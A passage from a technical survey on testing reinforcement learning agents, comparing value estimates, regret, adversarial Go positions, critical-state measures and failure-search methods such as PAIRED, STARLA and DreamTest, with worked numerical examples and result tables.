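| With the new generator's alterations | 23 | 1.65 | 46–59% |

The new generator's group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the older generator's group (p = 0.038). However, the researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the new generator's group and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered images, which could not apply to the control group, so the exclusions may have somewhat favoured the generators in the comparison.

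The groups that understood the agents better were not significantly better at picking the one that would score more points or survive longer. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps but scored 944 points, while the one with the normal reward survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues suggest that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more points. A viewer who understands an agent's strategy can therefore still misjudge its results if they don't know enough about the game.

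Participants who saw the older generator's images were significantly less satisfied than the control group, and people in both generator groups complained about *artefacts*, visual errors that the generator introduces. In an example from the paper, the new generator removes a ghost, and the agent heads straight for a pill it had avoided. A viewer can reasonably conclude that the ghost had kept it away. An artefact can look like a similar explanation, but when a generator removes Ms. Pac-Man herself, as in the scene mentioned earlier, the same reasoning makes no sense because there is no character left to move.

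Such an error probably arises because the character is small and the generator has no rule that the screen must contain exactly one player. The opposite error also occurs. When Olson and colleagues altered a Seaquest scene, their generator drew two submarines, although no training image contained two. People who know the game will recognise a missing or duplicate player as a mistake, but they are much less likely to recognise a missing ghost or bullet as one, because the image could equally be meant to show a state without it.

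In both studies, viewers could compare each altered state with a real original. A state from the 2019 search has no original, so viewers must judge the whole scene by what they know of the game. A direct test of the search would use a flawed agent and a sound one. One group of viewers would see the hopeless states that the search generates for each agent, and another would see the recorded frames that each agent rates lowest. The researchers would then count how many people in each group find the flaw.

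## Comparing the agent's estimate with what happens and what was possible

A viewer who judges an agent from selected states has to know what a good agent would do in them. Measurements can replace some of that knowledge. Ideally, a tester would have three numbers for each test state: the return the agent predicts, the return it achieves in rollouts from that state, and the best return any policy could achieve from there.

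### Three numbers for one state

The error in the agent's estimate is the predicted return minus the achieved return. The agent's *regret* is the best possible return minus the achieved return, which is the return it lost by acting suboptimally. As these invented cases show, a state can have a large error and no regret, or no error and a large regret.

| Predicted | Achieved | Best possible | Interpretation |
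|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 9 | Accurate estimate, nearly the best behaviour |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | False confidence and a mistake |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | False confidence, but no policy could do better |
| −9 | 5 | 5 | Needless pessimism, but the best behaviour |
| −9 | −9 | −9 | Unwinnable |
| −9 | −9 | 5 | Accurate estimate of an avoidable loss |

In the second row, rollouts are enough to show that the agent is overconfident, because it predicts 8 and gets 2. Rollouts do not show whether the agent made a mistake. For that, the tester needs the third number, which is 9 in the second row and 2 in the third.

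The last row shows what a missing behaviour looks like. An agent learns its values from what follows its own actions. If a submarine never surfaces in time, low oxygen always ends in suffocation, and the agent learns to assign low values to such states. These estimates are accurate, so a tester who compares predictions with rollouts finds nothing wrong. The states look unwinnable until someone finds a policy that survives.

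A search for hopeless states uses only the predicted return, so it can't distinguish between the last three rows. One row describes a flaw in the agent's behaviour, one a flaw in its estimates, and one no flaw.

All three numbers have to use the same rewards and the same discount factor. If rewards are limited to 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, earning one point at every decision forever gives a return of 20, so a tester can't compare such an agent's Q-values with its game score. When outcomes are random, the tester also needs many runs to measure the achieved return. In the earlier gamble between a clear road and an immediate crash, returns average 2 but vary so much that measuring the average to within 1 point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 140 runs.

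For a generated image, the tester has only the agent's prediction until someone rebuilds the scene in the simulator or finds a similar recorded state that the simulator can restart from.

### Why the most extreme estimates are often wrong

Suppose 1,000 states have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent's estimates of these values are unbiased, with independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of the 1,000 estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6.

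The true value of that state averages only about 2.3. Real differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of a high estimate is error. In general, if σᵥ is the spread of the true values and σₑ the spread of the errors, the expected true value of a state is

estimate × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

when both follow bell curves centred on zero. The table applies this to the highest-rated of 1,000 states.

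| Spread of the errors | Average top estimate | Average true value of that state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Searching more states makes the exaggeration worse. If the errors have a spread of 1, the top estimate is too high by about 1.1 among 10 states, 2.3 among 1,000 and 3.4 among a million.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart, a finding that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation results in 2007. An agent's most extreme ratings are therefore more trustworthy in a task where the true values of states differ a lot.

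In this illustration, the search overstates how good the selected state is, but the state is still much better than average, since 2.3 is well above 0. This may not hold when the agent's estimates are much less reliable for some states than for others. If 900 states have errors with a spread of 1 and the other 100 have errors with a spread of 5, the top estimate almost always belongs to one of the unreliable 100. That estimate averages about 12.8, while the state's true value averages about 0.5. This is a serious problem for generated images, because an agent's estimates are probably least reliable on images unlike those it trained on, and a search can move towards those images.

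Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it makes a similar selection among actions during training. In a search for high-value states, this bias and the search's selection of overestimates both raise the estimates. In a search for hopeless states, the bias still raises the estimates, but the search lowers them by selecting states that the agent underrates. A search for clear-cut states selects those where the agent overrates the best action and underrates the worst.

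Rollouts correct for this if the tester runs them after choosing the states, because their random variation is then independent of the errors that led to the choice. If the tester instead ranks states by the results of a few rollouts and keeps the worst, the selection biases those results, and the chosen states need new rollouts.

### Go positions that strong programs misjudge

A search can also target the agent's errors directly, if something more reliable than the agent is available to check them. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In these programs, a neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimated chance of winning. A tree search then looks ahead from the current position, and more *simulations* make the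 search more thorough.

The researchers took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, always inside territory that one side already controls. Nobody can compute the true value of most Go positions, so the researchers used KataGo, the strongest of the four programs they tested, as an *examiner* with 800 simulations. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points.

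They looked for two kinds of failure. The first is an error in the estimate, where the program's estimated chance of winning differs from the examiner's by at least 50 percentage points, although the two roughly agreed before the stones were added. The second is close to regret for a single move, where the program chooses a move that lowers its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, according to the examiner.

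The table covers KataGo on 19 games that another program had played against itself. It gives the percentage of games in which the search found at least one failure.

| Simulations per move | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
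| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

KataGo misjudges far fewer than 68 per cent of positions. At 50 simulations, the search for losing moves ran the program on about 90,000 positions per game and found roughly one failure for every 130,000 positions tried. Searching for failures this rare is practical because the search tries each altered position on the program first and runs the slow examiner only if the program's answer has changed enough, which filters out more than 99 per cent of the candidates.

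The examiner uses the same kind of network as the programs it checks, so the added stones could cause it to misjudge positions too. Lan's group therefore also had it evaluate the altered position after the move that was best in the original, and kept the higher of the two values. Three amateur players also looked at examples from a random sample of 100 and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases. They recognised every losing move by a network playing alone, but only 70 per cent of those by programs that searched ahead, so the judgement that the other 30 per cent were losing moves depends on the examiner.

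A program that plays well can still have fragile estimates. KataGo beat Leela Zero, another of the four programs, in more than 99 per cent of games, yet its network's estimated chance of winning was easier to disturb than Leela Zero's. Move quality was harder to disturb in stronger programs, and hardest in KataGo. A test that examines only agents' value estimates could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

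One cause was the order of play. The networks receive the recent moves as well as the board, and Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks relied too much on the last move. When the researchers averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves, the share of games with a losing move fell from 84 to 58 per cent for one stone and from 100 to 89 per cent for two.

Every altered position can arise through legal moves, but no sensible opponent would play the extra stones. The researchers had no systematic way to steer a program into these positions and left finding one as an open problem. The 2023 thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* points to simple opponent strategies that mislead AlphaZero's network in a similar way, although amateur players countered them easily. It raises the questions of why such simple play causes severe failures and whether better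 algorithms could prevent them.

### How often a critic ranks actions correctly

Go programs are unusual because a tester can check them against a much stronger version of the same player. For most agents, a tester has to check the value estimates against outcomes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, for an agent made from a small language model. The agent carries out household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward is 1 for completing the task within 40 steps, without discounting, so the critic's value estimates the agent's chance of success.

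At randomly chosen states, the researchers tried each of the agent's candidate actions in a copy of the game and recorded the critic's value for the state that followed. Huang and colleagues had suggested this one-step trial for agents that have only a critic. The researchers then had the agent continue three times from each resulting state to estimate each action's success rate. These success rates differed in 195 pairs of actions.

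| Pairs of actions | Critic puts the better action first |
|---|---|
| All 195 | 57% |
| Half with the smaller gaps between the critic's values | 53% |
| Quarter with the largest gaps | 71% |
| One action succeeded in all three runs, the other in none | 11 of 12 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the critic is almost useless for close decisions. Half of all pairs had a gap of 0.008 or less, which is under one percentage point in the chance of success. The critic is clearly better at large gaps, but the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps contains only about 49 pairs, so the 71 per cent measured there is compatible with a true rate of roughly 58 to 82 per cent.

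Some of the disagreement comes from chance in the outcomes, not from the critic. If one action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the worse action will often succeed more times in three runs of each. Leaving out ties, even a perfect critic would agree with such runs only about 63 per cent of the time. The 57 per cent therefore probably understates how well the critic ranks actions.

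Even this weak ranking was useful. The agent completed 56.9 per cent of its tasks when it chose among four candidate actions by majority vote, and 70.4 per cent when it chose the action whose next state the critic rated highest. A weak ranking can help because a wrong choice between two nearly equal actions does little harm, while a few correct choices at decisive moments can determine whether a task succeeds. A version that used the critic only to spot actions that finished the task at once reached 59.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from the critic's other choices.

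The result gives some support to searches for clear-cut states, since the largest gaps were also the most reliable. It does not show that the sizes of those gaps are right, and it covers only actions the agent proposed in states it had reached. A search that invents states could find large gaps where the critic's estimates are wrong.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the copy of the game with a learned model that predicts the next observation, and success was still 66.4 per cent. Unlike a simulator, such a model might let a tester try one step from a generated state. But its predictions were exact for 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, and for only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. A tester who generates unfamiliar states would often need predictions of the second kind.

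### Why both certainty and hesitation can mark a critical state

Huang and colleagues took low entropy as a sign of a critical state, because a policy that strongly favours one action presumably does so when the choice matters. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, found the opposite in a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. To measure how critical a state is, they have the agent pick its next action again several times, let it finish each attempt by always choosing its most probable output, and calculate the standard deviation of the final reward. This measure does not use the agent's values.

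By this measure, more than half of the 294 states, which came from 70 tasks, had almost no effect on the outcome. About 10 per cent had a standard deviation above 0.4. For a reward of 0 or 1, that means that, depending on its choice at that one step, the agent succeeds in at least a fifth of the attempts and fails in at least a fifth. The critical states had higher entropy than the others (p = 0.002). The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one in about 71 per cent of cases, counting ties as half.

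Both findings can be correct because the two groups measure different things. Suppose a car can either brake or keep its speed, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Only braking succeeds when a pedestrian is ahead, but either choice succeeds at a fork where both roads lead to the same place.

| State | Probability of each action | Entropy | Spread of outcomes under the policy | Best minus worst action |
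|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, well-trained car | 99% / 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Pedestrian, undecided car | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fork, undecided car | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork, car with a habit | 99% / 1% | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that the pedestrian matters equally in the first two rows. But the well-trained car almost always brakes, so repeating its choice hardly changes the outcome. Shen's measure depends on which actions the policy takes. If the policy always takes the same action, both the entropy and the spread are zero. High entropy makes a spread possible but does not guarantee it, as the undecided car at the fork shows.

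Huang's group had trained their policies to act at random wherever the action makes little difference, which removes most cases like the one in the last row. Low entropy then marks decisions that matter and that the policy has already settled, so it helps show what a finished policy treats as important. Shen and colleagues wanted to find decisions that further training could still improve, which are those where entropy is high and the choice of action affects the result.

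Entropy also means something slightly different when the agent is a language model. Its actions are pieces of text, so two wordings of the same web search count as different actions. The agent can therefore have high entropy even when it has decided what to do.

Neither sign reveals a missing behaviour, because the measure doesn't cover actions the agent never tries. If a submarine never surfaces, its other actions may all end in suffocation, so the spread of outcomes is zero however much the agent hesitates among them.

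Later events can also produce a spread of outcomes that has nothing to do with the action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, found a group of runs in which a language model had responded in the same acceptable way every time, by declining to act while a tool was unavailable. The reward still swung between 0 and 1 because of what happened afterwards. They separate the two causes with a standard identity:

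total variance = variance between the actions' average rewards + average variance within each action

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions equally often and succeeds half the time overall. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the total variance in outcomes is 0.25. If one action always succeeds and the other always fails, all of that variance is between the actions. If each action succeeds half the time, all of it is within the actions, and choosing differently would not change the success rate. The researchers tell these cases apart by holding each action fixed and repeating what comes after it.

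Their definition of a critical state applies to a kind of step in a task, for a particular model, and has three conditions:

- The reward used to judge the step must capture how the action affects success.
- There must be *headroom*, meaning that some action has a higher average reward than a reference policy achieves.
- The average reward must vary between the actions that the model actually takes.

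In tasks where a needed tool was missing at first, this variance was 0.027 for the model's response after the tool became available and 0.010 for its response before. Training on the later response raised accuracy from 14 to 28.3 per cent, while training on the earlier one lowered it to 9.5 per cent. In tasks where a piece of information was missing, the method selected the earlier response, but the gain was only 3.8 points, compared with 1 point for the later response.

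When the agent is missing a behaviour, a state can meet the second condition but fail the third. In the (−9, −9, 5) case, there is headroom because a better action exists. But if the agent never takes that action, its rewards may not vary, and then the state fails the third condition. Excluding such states makes sense when choosing what to train on, since an agent can't learn from an action it never tries. A tester looking for flaws should drop the third condition or count every available action equally. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Karino and colleagues that counts actions equally, but it uses learned Q-values and so depends on their accuracy.

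### What counts as a bug in a policy

Headroom requires some idea of what a better policy would achieve. Researchers in automated planning, where a program receives an exact description of the possible actions and their effects, have turned this idea into a definition of a bug. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call a state s a bug in a policy π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

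where V^π(s) is the result the policy achieves from s and V*(s) is the best result any policy could achieve. The result can be the cost of a plan, or simply 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. With returns, a bug is a state with positive regret. In the invented table, (8, 2, 9) and (−9, −9, 5) are bugs, as strictly speaking is (8, 8, 9), while (8, 2, 2) and (−9, −9, −9) are not. The agent's prediction plays no part in the definition.

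Earlier testing methods often counted any failure as a bug, which can be misleading because some states have no solution. In the planning study, researchers tested neural policies on thousands of generated states, favouring those where the policy does badly. In seven of the ten planning problems, every action is reversible or close to it, so a solution always exists and every failure is a bug. For the other three, the researchers wrote exact checks for whether a state was solvable. Of the states where the policy failed, only 1.1 per cent were bugs on a block-stacking puzzle, 4.6 per cent on a tile-painting problem, and none on the third problem. No policy could have succeeded from the other states.

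A state can be a bug even if the policy's next action is fine, because the mistake may come later. Counting only states where the next action is itself wrong would miss some failures. For example, a car might face two junctions, each with a road to the destination and a road to the other junction. If time doesn't matter, driving to the other junction is harmless, since the destination can still be reached from there. But a policy that does this at both junctions never arrives, even though no single move puts the destination out of reach.

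To confirm a bug, a tester has to find a better plan than the policy's. If the policy's plan costs 10, finding one that costs 8 is enough. A proof that no plan can cost less than 6 doesn't show whether any plan costs less than 10. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that such lower bounds don't help confirm bugs, even when the tester compares two states. Lower bounds can still rule out a bug, because if no plan can cost less than 10, the policy's plan is optimal.

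It is easier to show that a state was survivable than to show that it wasn't. One good run from a low-oxygen state, by a human player or another agent, would show that a submarine could have survived there, though a game with random events would require several. If ten attempts fail, the state may be unwinnable or the players may be too weak. A stronger reference policy gives only a lower limit on the best possible return, so regret measured against it is also a lower limit on the true regret, apart from noise in the runs. When the reference does worse than the agent, it gives no information about what was possible.

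To look for better outcomes with little computation, the researchers tried every sequence of up to two actions and let the tested policy continue from there. This confirmed 97.8 per cent of the states where the policy avoidably failed on a transport problem, but only 19.8 per cent on a problem about visiting every cell of a grid. The method works when one or two good decisions are enough for the policy to recover, but fails when the policy lacks a skill it needs repeatedly, as one would expect with a missing behaviour. Obtaining meaningful results took hours.

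Checking only for safety can be much faster. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) counts a state as a bug if the policy might reach an unsafe state from it but another policy could guarantee safety. A car accelerating towards a wall is in such a state, unless the crash was already unavoidable. Every earlier state on the way to the wall is also a bug by this definition, including the one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. The paper therefore also looks for the *fault*, the decision that takes the agent from a state where it could guarantee safety to one where it might no longer be able to.

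A *solver*, a program that searches through the possible actions and outcomes, decided most states in less than a second. The best method identified at least one fault in 86 per cent of unsafe runs, and usually exactly one. The remaining runs don't necessarily contain a fault, since some may start in states where no policy is safe.

These results come from tasks such as block puzzles, balancing a pole and driving a truck along a line. The solver needs an exact model of what each action can do, which a tester rarely has for a camera image of a street. It also considers the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. If a truck's brakes had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, Jain and colleagues' definition would treat that failure like any other outcome, so a decision can count as a fault even though it almost never leads to harm.

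### Regret between two learners

If no solver or stronger policy is available, one can train a second agent and compare it with the first. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as PAIRED, to generate training environments that are hard but solvable.

A search for test states that minimises the agent's return tends to find unwinnable states. The same problem arises when a program is rewarded for generating hard environments that lower the agent's return. In a maze, the easiest way to do that is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero and learns nothing, because no policy could have scored more.

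PAIRED trains three programs together. The *adversary* builds each maze by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Two agents, the *protagonist* and the *antagonist*, try to solve it. The researchers want to improve the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, which serves as an estimate of regret. Here are three invented mazes.

| Maze | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Estimated regret |
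|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long corridor with two turns | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that minimises the protagonist's return would choose the walled-off goal. One that maximises estimated regret would choose the corridor, because the antagonist's success shows that the corridor can be solved. If faster solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. This helps a tester because simple failures are easier to understand.

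In two large human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 and 18 per cent of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that only lowered their return succeeded in 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers lifted the limit on its strength, the adversary that minimised return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. These experiments show that regret leads to better training environments, but they did not measure how many of a finished agent's flaws the method would find.

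Dennis and colleagues calculate regret from the antagonist's best run and the protagonist's average. Suppose both agents solve a maze half the time and each gets four attempts. The antagonist's best score averages about 0.94 and the protagonist's average is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 even though the agents are equally good. This estimate is reasonable in a maze with fixed rules, because one success proves that a route exists and a better policy could take it every time. In an environment with random events, a lucky run is much weaker evidence of what a better policy could achieve reliably, and the search would favour states where luck strongly affects the score.

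The estimate also depends on how good the antagonist is. If neither agent has learned to surface for air, both get −9 in a state where 5 was possible, and the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an unwinnable state. Two agents with the same design, reward and training are quite likely to lack the same behaviour. An antagonist with a different design, more training or human demonstrations would be more likely to have the behaviour that the first agent lacks.

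## Searching a simulator for states in which the agent fails

A tester with a simulator can change the starting conditions, such as the layout of a maze, the pose of a robot or the positions of other cars, and run the agent from there. This avoids the doubts about generated images, because every failure found this way has happened in the simulator. But a good agent seldom fails and each attempt requires a full run, so the tester needs some way to choose which starting conditions to try.

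### Failures on simple mazes

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, tested agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched people's average performance on randomly generated mazes. The researchers searched for maze layouts that make the agent fail, and found some in which it never reaches the goal. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, so a tester who tried only hard mazes could have missed them.

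The same mazes also made other agents fail, including some with very different designs, so a tester can reuse them on the next agent. But comparing two agents, as PAIRED does, can miss a flaw they share, even if their designs differ.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that, after about 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 would produce two or three falls, too few to show what they have in common. Earlier in training it fell much more often, and the training log recorded the starting pose each time. The researchers used this log to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from a given starting pose. The network also receives the stage of training and how randomly the agent was acting, so a tester can use it to estimate the finished agent's probability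 of failure.

The search then takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of starts at random, in the same way as for ordinary episodes.
2. Score each one with the failure predictor.
3. Run the agent from the start with the highest score.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

The researchers do not search all conceivable starts for the highest score, because the predictor may be wrong about the start that gets it. An agent's most extreme Q-values can be wrong in the same way. The search only requires the scores to be in the right order. If the predictor gives two starts a 20 and a 2 per cent chance of failure when the true chances are 0.2 and 0.02 per cent, the search still picks the start where failure is more likely.

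The table shows how many runs each method needs on average to find a failure. Each figure is the median for five agents.

| Task | Random starts | Starts that caused failures in training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | – | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to a first fall drops from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to 76 minutes counting the time to train the predictor. Repeating the starting states that led to failures in training is much simpler and often helps, but it found no failures on one of the five humanoids because the agent had learned to handle all of those states.

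The assumption that the finished agent fails much like its weaker versions probably holds when the agent never learned a behaviour. A submarine that never surfaces runs out of oxygen at every stage of training, so the log contains many examples. But a flaw that appears late, such as a risky shortcut that only a skilled driver can attempt, may not appear in the early records.

The predictor is a kind of value estimate. It predicts the undiscounted return of an imaginary opponent who earns 1 whenever the agent fails. A crash at the end of a long run therefore counts in full, though it may barely affect the agent's own Q-values.

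### From finding failures to estimating how common they are

A guided search favours bad starts, so its failures do not show how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Uesato's group corrected for this with *importance sampling*, which gives less weight to the kinds of start that the search tries too often. If f is the predicted probability of failure from a start, the tester keeps that start with probability √f and runs the agent from it. The estimated failure rate is

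P = Z × average of (C / √f)

where C is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and Z is the average of √f over ordinary starts.

Suppose 1 per cent of a car's starts are on icy roads, and the predicted probability of failure is 0.25 for icy starts and 0.000025 for dry ones. The tester keeps each start with a probability equal to the square root of that prediction, which is 0.5 for icy starts and 0.005 for dry ones, so about half of all runs take place on ice. To correct for the extra icy runs, the tester counts a crash on ice as about 0.02 of a crash and a crash on a dry road as about 2 crashes.

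To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, random testing needed 510,000 episodes, while this method needed 15,000. For driving, random testing needed 11,000 and this method 750. The researchers checked the estimates against failure rates from 20 million random episodes of the humanoid and 5 million of driving.

If the predictor misses one kind of failure, the tester will rarely try the starting states that cause it, and the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers suggest also running random tests and using their estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

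The method can also help to choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so the tester could not rank those 36. Using the guided estimates, the researchers selected a version more than three times as robust. This correction isn't possible for states from a generator unless the tester knows how likely each one is in ordinary use.

### Searches that use the agent's own values

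STARLA, a method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses Q-values to predict which runs will fail. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe its main steps:

1. Use the agent's Q-values to turn the sequence of states in a run into a string of zeros and ones.
2. Train a *random forest*, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to estimate from this string how likely the run is to fail. The training data are runs with known outcomes.
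3. Search for runs that the forest considers likely to fail.

One simple way to build such a string is to round the car's Q-values to whole numbers and group states whose rounded values match. The open road becomes (5, 5, 5), the lorry (−4, −4, −4) and the slow traffic (2, 1, −3). Each group gets one digit, which is 1 if the run passes through that group and 0 otherwise. A run that meets the open road and the traffic but no lorry is encoded as 101. If runs with a 1 in the last place often end in a crash, the forest learns to associate that 1 with a higher risk of crashing.

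In such a scheme, the Q-values only sort states into groups, so they do not have to be accurate. If crashes often follow states that the agent rates at (5, 5, 5), the forest can learn to associate that rating with crashes. The scheme fails when a relevant difference between states does not affect the Q-values. If the presence of a cyclist does not change them, a road with a cyclist and an empty road fall into the same group, and the forest can't distinguish them.

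DRLFuzz, by Wan and colleagues, is a form of *fuzzing*, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. According to Lin and his co-authors, DRLFuzz uses the gradient of the Q-network to determine how to change each starting input, or *seed*, and guides the search with a measure of *coverage*, which is how much the tests have already explored.

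DRLFuzz takes a starting state, computes how each number in it affects the agent's Q-values, uses this gradient to change the numbers, and runs the agent from the new state. The 2019 search also follows a gradient through the agent, but it changes a point in a latent space. Because DRLFuzz changes a starting state in the simulator, the tester can see what the agent does from that state.

The approach is simplest when the agent's inputs are quantities the simulator can set, such as a position or a speed. For an agent that sees camera images, the gradient shows which pixels to change, but a simulator usually cannot start from altered pixels. The gradient is also zero for anything the agent ignores.

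### Recorded failures that no longer occur

INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella published in 2024, builds on the idea of a failure predictor. According to *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), INDAGO trains a small neural network on the starting conditions and outcomes in the agent's training log. It then alters recorded failures to raise the predicted probability of failure, using either a *genetic algorithm*, which mutates a set of candidates and keeps the best, or *hill climbing*, which improves one candidate in small steps. The tester runs the agent only from the resulting starting conditions.

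Xu's group found two problems with how earlier studies had evaluated such methods. One is that the failures in the log were recorded during training, and the finished agent may not repeat them. When the researchers ran the finished agent from recorded starts, about 60 per cent of the failures on a parking task became successes, as did about 59 per cent for a humanoid and 38 per cent for a car called DonkeyCar. Chance explains some of this, since 406 starts on the humanoid task changed from success to failure, almost as many as the 439 that changed the other way.

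A search that starts from known failures may also find the same ones again. In one DonkeyCar experiment, a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. Counting all of them would have given the search a success rate of 74 per cent. Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure only if the finished agent fails and the starting conditions differ from those of every recorded failure.

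Their own method, DreamTest, replaces the small network with a world model, which learns from every step in the training log how the environment responds and what the agent tends to do. Given a starting condition, the model predicts several possible runs. For each step of a predicted run, it estimates the probability that the run ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two and adds the products across steps to score the run. If a run has a 20 per cent chance of ending at a bend, where the estimated failure probability is 0.9, and otherwise continues to the finish, where it is 0.1, the run's score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The final score is the average over the predicted runs.

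The table gives the average number of new failures in 50 simulator runs. The first two rows combine ten copies of each predictor and show the search that worked best on each task.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other failure predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best of random starts and two versions of the fuzzer MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

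Any good failure predictor clearly helps here. DreamTest's lead over the other predictors is less certain. On the humanoid it could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and the choice of search method matters as much as the choice of predictor. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest found only 3.8 new failures on DonkeyCar, and two of the five simpler predictors found more.

Imagining the run helps most when the outcome depends on what happens along the way. On DonkeyCar, scoring the starting conditions directly instead of imagining the run lowered the failure-ranking score from 0.39 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On the humanoid, the score barely changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot stays up.

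A failure counts as new even if its start differs from a recorded one only in the fourth decimal place of one number. Because this requirement is so weak, the researchers also grouped the new failures by how the run unfolded. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm's 3.8 new failures fell into 1.1 groups on average. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 fresh candidates and the tester ran the top ones, the 12.2 new failures fell into an average of 4.8 groups. A new failure may also be unavoidable, because the definition does not require that some other policy could have succeeded.

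### Starting with what people expect to be hard

Many fuzzers look for failures near starts that earn the agent a low reward. This works only if the reward falls as the agent gets closer to failing. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns 500 points. A start from which the pole nearly falls scores the same as an easy one, so the reward cannot guide the search. Q-values could have the same problem. If they were accurate, they would differ only by small estimation errors across all starts from which the agent succeeds, and a search among those starts would be following those errors.

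Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, instead begins where people who know the task would expect the agent to fail, then spreads tests as evenly as it can. Suppose a starting condition ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest earlier test. The edge at 1 is 0.3 away, so the next test is at or near 1. If the starting condition has several dimensions, the method chooses one value at a time, beginning with the dimension that has the largest gap.

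Because this rule favours the edges, it suits tasks in which extreme starts are hardest, such as balancing. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers expected the hardest start to be at the bottom with no speed, so they rearranged the range of starting states to make tests meant for the edges land in the middle.

They trained agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests and measured how many tests each method needed to find a first failure. The table shows averages over 20 repeats.

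| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Diffusion-based generator | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

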